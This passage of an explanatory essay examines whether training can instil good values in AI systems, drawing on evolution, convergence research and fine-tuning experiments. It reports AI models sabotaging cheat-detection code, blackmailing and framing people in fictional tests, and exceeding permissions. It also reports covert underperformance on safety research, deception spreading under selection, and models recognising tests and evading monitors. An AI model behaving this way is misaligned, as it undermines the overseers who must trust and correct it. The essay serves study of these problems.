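Gillen replies that MacAskill has misread the book. On Gillen's reading, the analogy supports one premise, that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book's other premises are that some complications are hard to notice or repair, and that some appear only after a system has reflected at length, modified itself or built other systems. The conclusion that alignment is unrealistically difficult at present depends on all of these.

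Gillen's version is the better argument, but it depends mostly on added premises that need evidence from AI systems rather than from evolution. We can't learn from human history how hard it is to spot a bad preference in a neural network, because nobody was inspecting our ancestors for bad preferences.

### Human values as an unplanned hit

Some optimists draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that since one search has found human values, another might too. The usual reply is that a search that has produced one set of values can probably produce another, but we would not expect it to be the same set. Nobody chose human values as a target in advance. Selection produced some set of values, and we call them good because they are ours.

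Any minds that a search produces will tend to approve of their own values. We would therefore approve of ours whether the chance of a search producing values that humans would accept was one in two or one in a billion, so our approval is not evidence about how high that chance is.

Pope and others answer that the relevant search is the learning that happens inside each brain. A baby starts with fairly crude rewards, such as those for sugar and warmth, and learns values that go well beyond them. On their theory, human values are a compromise among many simple learned drives, so they should stay much the same if details of the rewards change. Someone who grew up with the rewards for spiders and small furry animals swapped would have odd tastes but could still get along with other people. Pope and others want to understand this learning process well enough to reproduce its important parts in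 an AI, without imitating evolution.

The search inside the brain has run in billions of people, and most end up with values that others can live with. But these runs all started from nearly the same genome, so they are strong evidence only about the human starting point. Selection among humans also led humans to care about humans, and a similar process among AI systems might lead them to care about each other without necessarily protecting humans. One sceptic suggested running a small simulated evolution twice and checking how much the inhabitants of one world would approve of the other, but saw no way to make this work with current simulations.

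### Are kindness, fairness and curiosity convergent?

A second search would be more likely to find values close to those the first one found if some pressure pushed all searches towards similar values. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that competition does this. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and many human feelings help to keep cooperation going. Affection helps members secure allies, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Curiosity has a different use, since anything that learns by trial and error has to explore.

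Game theory supports the part about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single round, betrayal always pays more. Now suppose they meet repeatedly, and one player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Constant betrayal earns 5 points once and 1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is always w, constant cooperation is worth more when

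3 / (1 − w) > 5 + w / (1 − w)

which means when w is above one half. Above two-thirds, no other strategy does better than cooperating.

The points do not depend on motives, though. A player who likes the other and a player who cooperates only because it scores higher make the same moves until betrayal becomes safe. If retaliation stopped working, so that betrayal earned 5 points every round, betrayal would outscore cooperation at every value of w.

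Soares makes a similar point against the idea that niceness is convergent. Niceness helped our ancestors form alliances and so raise more children, but a reputation for honesty could serve the same purpose, as could having a mind that others can inspect or merging with an ally. Even agents that came to care about their partners could differ in how much they care, how patient they are and what they count as cheating. Human empathy may also depend on a shortcut, in which the brain models other people with the same machinery it uses to model itself, so that imagining their pain hurts. An AI with a different architecture might lack this shortcut. A system that examined its own motives might also keep cooperating as a strategy but discard its affection for its partners.

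The shortcut is a hypothesis, as Soares says, and there is some evidence against it. Sociopaths have not taken over the human population, which suggests that people are fairly good at detecting false friends and that real concern for others benefits those who have it.

The evidence for convergent evolution is strong for cooperation, which has evolved many times in insects as well as mammals, but weaker for kindness. Millidge points to the affection that pets show, but dogs, cats and humans may have inherited much of it from a common mammalian ancestor, and people also bred dogs for it. Some social insects die defending their hive, but this protects close relatives and does not require concern for outsiders. As with eyes and brains, the broad function recurs more reliably than any one mechanism for it.

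*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the common argument that any superintelligence would have humanlike feelings, including a love of novelty. The earlier slot machine example supports this for curiosity. A stable world requires only a little exploring, and a learner can do it without enjoying it.

Millidge does not expect human-like values to evolve everywhere, and lists conditions that favour them:

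| Condition | How it favours recognisable values | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | Gaps in capability may be very large |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation leaves both sides better off | Systems that each pursue one goal have less to trade |
| A risk of cheating | Many values exist to deter it | Systems may be able to read each other's internal states |
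| Memory and reputation | Betrayal has later costs | Agents that merge may have no lasting identity |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | Probably no obstacle |
| Limited computing power | Rules such as "do not steal" replace calculation | Systems may calculate when betrayal pays |

Fairness seems to depend especially on equal power, and the same may be true of rules against theft and murder. Millidge adds that an agent stronger than each of the others may still be weaker than all of them together, so coalitions may matter for a long time.

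In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete*, Carlsmith asks whether good values are inherently a disadvantage in competition. Suppose one system reinvests all its profit and grows by 10% a year, while a more generous one gives away a tenth of its profit and grows by 9%. After 500 years the selfish system is 96 times as large. Millidge answers that competition in nature rarely leaves a single winner, because when one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet are very diverse. But a diverse population of AI systems could contain none that cared about humans.

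### When selection produces selfish systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones resemble old ones, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too, and that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection tends to produce animals that put their own survival and resources first, whereas breeders can select for docility. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting its rivals in the wild. Developers also copy ideas from one another and make large deliberate changes, so the process is even less like ordinary evolution.

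Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control. They are less worried about market competition, because flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But passengers find out when a plane crashes, whereas a customer may never find out that an AI system gave a pleasing but false answer.

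A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is circular, since a system must already be selfish to want to hide it. But deception can also start as a chance variation and spread if it improves the score.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this possibility, starting from ordinary biology, where frequent mutation can keep a population away from the highest fitness peak. Suppose ten traits matter and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. By Harris's formula, the population's growth factor per generation is 0.8% of the fitness at the summit, because most offspring land too far down the slope. On a peak ten times as wide, it is 61%, so the narrow peak must be about 75 times as high for its population to grow faster. Experiments with viruses have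 confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

AI systems that design their successors can make much larger changes than mutations do, and in a chosen direction. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which no lineage ever returns to an earlier point. The share x of program n in the next generation is

xₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ xₘ(t) / f̄(t)

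Here the programs determine Qₙₘ, the probability that program m designs program n. Humans determine fₘ, the computing power they give to m's descendants, and f̄ is the average of f across the population.

In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs a slightly worse successor. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants, so a strong program that designs poor successors loses in the end. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve past gains while other programs keep exploring.

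Reaching the highest fitness is good only if fitness measures what people want. Harris considers the case where fitness is the sum of two terms, one for real capability and one for deceiving human evaluators, and shows that the population then approaches the maximum of both. For example, suppose two self-copying programs each score 10 for capability, and one gains an extra point by deception. The deceptive one would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 generations, without any program having to intend this.

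The result depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that capability and deception evolve independently and that AI systems do not communicate, combine their code, or react to people or each other. The theorem also gives no time limit, and in practice developers could notice the deception and change f. However, a population in which almost every program is good may still be unsafe if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe.

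Harris suggests giving computing power to programs that do well on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task, instead of relying on human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer help them reproduce. This approach is hard to apply to values because nobody has an objective test of kindness. If developers reward only what a machine can check, they do not directly select for good values, and any good values that reduce performance will tend to disappear.

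## What trained language models show about hitting a value target

Researchers can train language models many times, change one thing and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether kindness would appear again. Training a model to behave well in some situations and then testing it in others gives the most direct evidence on whether a search can hit a value target. If separately trained models end up alike, success with one is also better evidence about the next.

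### Do separately trained models converge?

At every layer, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's representation. In a typical language model, the representation of "apple" is closer to that of "pear" than to that of "tractor". We can compare two models by looking at which inputs each one places close together. We often can't compare their lists number by number, because the models have different numbers of neurons.

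*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting text, even though it had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, the most capable ones also resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

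Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Part of their explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for every task. Another part is that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one.

Some of this convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why bigger models look more alike than they are. First, when each representation contains thousands of numbers and the test has only about a thousand items, many similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated data. Second, researchers tend to report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and deeper models have more pairs of layers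 that could produce a high score by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recorded the scores that chance alone could produce, and counted only similarity above that level.

Across 204 pairs of models, this correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap between neighbours. More capable models agree more on which items are neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement on the distances between them.

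A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that the important contrast is between which items are linked and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global similarity. For each model, You, Jang and colleagues connected all 1,024 items using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. This global comparison ignores distances, and it showed the same convergence as the neighbour lists. When they also required shared links to have similar lengths, the scores fell. At a setting where a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight by 63%, they were less than 6% of their former level. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of the more capable models shrank too. These models seem to converge on which items are linked, but not on the distances between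 them.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why models agree on which things are similar but differ on the distances between them. They treat each item as having a few attributes out of a very large number. Every good model represents an apple as a fruit, edible and round, and so places it near other things with those attributes. But each model gives the attributes different weights, which changes the distances. They also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. The noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the noise. If the same holds for moral concepts, models will agree least about unusual situations, and agreement may be especially important there.

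Some evidence suggests that models also converge with brains. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans of four people looking at pictures, and found that better models resembled the brains more closely. The correlation between performance and resemblance was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, falling to 0.54 and 0.31 after they controlled for model size. They used the same kind of measure that showed much less of a trend after the recalibration, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

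All these models learned from pictures people took and text people wrote. They are like closely related species, whose convergence is weaker evidence than convergence between distant relatives such as sharks and dolphins. Their convergence still indicates what training on human data tends to produce, which is useful to know because developers will probably keep using such data.

### The same map with different goals

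Two systems with identical knowledge of the world could still use it differently. A chess program that plays to win and one that plays to lose both need to judge which positions are strong. Both could represent the board identically until the last step, where one picks the best move and the other picks the worst.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs when a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We cannot tell from measures of similarity whether this state represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". On the theories Landau and Keren discuss, the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system uses the state for. So we can know that two models have similar internal structures without knowing what either represents, let alone what it pursues.

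Convergence makes a capable model more likely to have a concept close to what people mean by "good", but not more likely to act on that concept.

### When concepts agree only in ordinary cases

The shared concept of "good" may be less robust than it looks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, compares concepts with features that evolve repeatedly in separate lineages. It contrasts this view with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world itself supplies certain concepts, such as the temperature of a gas, and that almost any capable learner will find them. The newer hypothesis is only that similar learners with similar data and pressures arrive at similar concepts. If the learners or the pressures change, the concepts may differ.

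The essay's main example is image classifiers. A standard classifier's concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs. But if someone searches for tiny pixel changes that will fool the classifier, they soon find a picture that it labels a toaster but people still see as an apple.

Stanislav Fort and colleagues reduced the problem by giving a classifier each picture at several resolutions at once and requiring the answers to agree. Changes that fool the new classifier tend to make sense to people. The search turns a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white pixels as snow, and it turns an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. So training on pictures from the internet can produce human-like visual concepts, but in this case it did so only after the engineers added the right constraint.

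The essay then applies this to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, which some people think has learned a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, it should survive further training and heavy use. If it is only convergent, the model may agree with us in nearly all ordinary cases and still go wrong when a powerful search optimises for its concept. The search will find the cases where that concept differs from ours, as with any imperfect proxy. The essay's author does not know which is true, and worries that the second possibility would look just like success for a long time.

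Several readers found the distinction unclear. One argued that every learner needs to predict well and save time and memory, so a concept that follows from those needs alone would be natural in the relevant sense. That reader guessed that "good" is not such a concept. Another pointed out that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people, so our idea of goodness may recur across human cultures but not among intelligent bees. A third replied that instincts differ from concepts, since people understand altruism perfectly well without being wholly altruistic by instinct.

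I find the third point persuasive. A language model can pick up the concept from text without sharing the evolutionary history behind it. But that supports only the claim that models can have the concept, and the classifiers went wrong even though they had a concept of apples. Engineers could see those errors because anyone can tell that the picture still shows an apple. Errors about what is good may be harder to see, because people often disagree about it and a strong optimiser may propose things that nobody has thought about before.

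One reader suggested training one model on another's answers to a limited set of questions, then checking whether the two agree on other questions. This would measure whether two learners extend a concept in the same way, which matters more than whether they agree on familiar examples.

### Insecure code and bad character

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, show how a model applies what it learns about conduct to new situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for programming help and received code with security holes that the answers did not mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as wishing to rule over humans, while the original model practically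 never did. The same code had almost no such effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on wrong advice causes more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a stronger effect in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of its answers were aligned. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, over 40% were misaligned. The rate was highest on questions about safety and lower on everyday personal matters.

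These results are mainly about staying at a target. Each model began as an assistant that behaved acceptably on ordinary questions, and training on a few thousand examples from one subject was enough to change its behavior on other subjects.

### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model that is harmful only about medicine and a model that is harmful in general can fit a set of bad medical answers equally well. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that training on such answers produced the generally harmful model unless they penalised changes in its answers on other subjects. With that penalty, they could produce a model that was harmful only about medicine.

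*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which reviews this research, notes that the broad solution also reached a lower loss on the narrow data. That solution withstood random disturbances better too, so on a fitness landscape it would be both the higher peak and the flatter one. This is plausibly because pre-training has already taught the model about many kinds of harmful character, and strengthening an existing tendency may take a smaller change than learning to be harmful only about medicine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* partly supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that is associated with toxic characters and is especially strong in the misaligned models.

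In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better solutions by training one model on one set of examples with 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None of the schedules improved the model's behavior on other subjects without raising the training loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution is the easy one to find, but the evidence is limited because the search covered only one combination of model and examples.

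Other results make the bad solution look less universal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 questions from real conversations. They used each original model's representations to measure how far a question was from the training examples. The further away the question, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they rewrote the same content in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by about half. Models told to act as an evil character were harmful at every distance, so fine-tuning had evidently not just switched the models to such a character.

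Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data also helps prevent the broad solution. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary conversations and risky or wrong advice. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The ordinary conversations probably worked much like Soligo and colleagues' penalty, because a generally harmful model would do badly on them.

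In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model's quick and apparently lasting recovery depended partly on a superficial feature of the training text, the length of the answers. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

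So I doubt that good or bad character has a basin of a fixed width. Training on conversational bad advice easily makes a model broadly misaligned when nothing counters it, but this happens much less easily when the format changes or ordinary examples are included. The width of a basin depends on the training process as well as the destination, just as whether evolution can reach a genetic peak depends on which mutations can occur. These experiments don't imply that the broad solution has to be bad. If a model can generalize from bad advice to bad conduct, it might generalize from good reasoning to good conduct in the same way.

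### Learning to cheat

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but they do train models on tasks with faulty tests. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

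Ordinary safety training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversations but not in tasks where it acted on its own. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. In the experiment with insecure code, saying that the code was for a security class had the same effect. What a model learns from an action seems to depend on what the action implies about the character of whoever performs it.

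The flawed reward therefore taught the model to cheat and also changed behavior that the reward did not measure, so an error in one proxy moved the system away from a wider target.

### Training that carried over

The best evidence that training can also spread good conduct is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation where a model could use tools and act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AI systems in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI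 in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The first attempt, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons helped much more. So did a set of examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the three tests |
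|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples did as well as the best of the other sets with 1/28 as much text, and gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

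The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, without any example conversations, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of unused tools to the safety training reduced misbehaviour too. More varied training made a narrow solution less likely to fit the training data, as randomly placing the coins did in CoinRun.

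I think this is a real but partial success at reaching the target. Training on advice to users changed the model's own actions, and memorising answers to the tests can't explain that, since the training examples contained no such temptations. But the tests were fictional. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of their data before choosing the best, so their figures show how well carefully chosen training can carry over, not how well training usually does. A blackmail rate of 19% would also be alarming in a system with real power.

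Documents can also help determine which values a model learns from examples of good behaviour, because the same examples are consistent with several sets of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, after pre-training and before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

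### Training that did not carry over

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but it is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. Their most obvious method, training on situations like the tests, improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Most attempts at alignment training may generalize poorly even if a few succeed.

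OpenAI described a more troubling case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. To measure this, they gave it programming tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

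The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work like teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. On that reading, the fault was a near miss rather than a lack of values, because the model's reluctance was defensible but it was not honest about it. But the association does not establish that the doubts caused the poor work, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

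It did find that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, so the result is about staying at the target as well as reaching it. In the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, the gains from documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, tasks and rewards, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Together the results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably preserve or destroy good conduct.

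The gap of six percentage points is more serious than its size suggests because the work affected is safety research. Hopes for a wide basin around corrigible behaviour depend on systems helping people find and fix the systems' remaining faults. A model that secretly does worse at this research weakens that process, even if its reasons are partly good.

### How much a good test result can establish

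A few months before that report, the same model had done extremely well on another test of conduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This was probably a real improvement in that kind of situation, but the test did not reveal Astra's covert underperformance, a problem the older model did not have.

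A perfect test score only limits how often a model fails, even at the behaviour the test measures. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the usual 95% limit. At that rate, a model that performed a million such tasks a day would fail 10,000 times. This limit assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Training on situations that resemble a test also makes the test less informative about behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations that resembled the blackmail test, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

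Passing tests is also weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model can recognise tests. Suppose that a well-behaved system passes every test, while a badly behaved one passes every test it recognises and half of the rest. If the badly behaved system recognises one test in ten, it passes 55% of them, and ten passes in a row favour good behaviour by about 400 to 1. If it recognises nine in ten, it passes 95%, and the same run favours good behaviour by less than 2 to 1.

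The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor did, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less informative. A model that recognises tests might behave just as well outside them, but test results can't rule out that it behaves well only because it is being tested.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But Astra relies less on such reasoning than earlier models, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that nothing else available is a good substitute for monitoring it. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the covert underperformance. Researchers could measure it without reading the model's reasoning, because they only had to change the stated purpose of a task and compare the scores. Such comparisons are a useful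 addition to ordinary tests, at least until a model learns to recognise them and performs the same on both versions.
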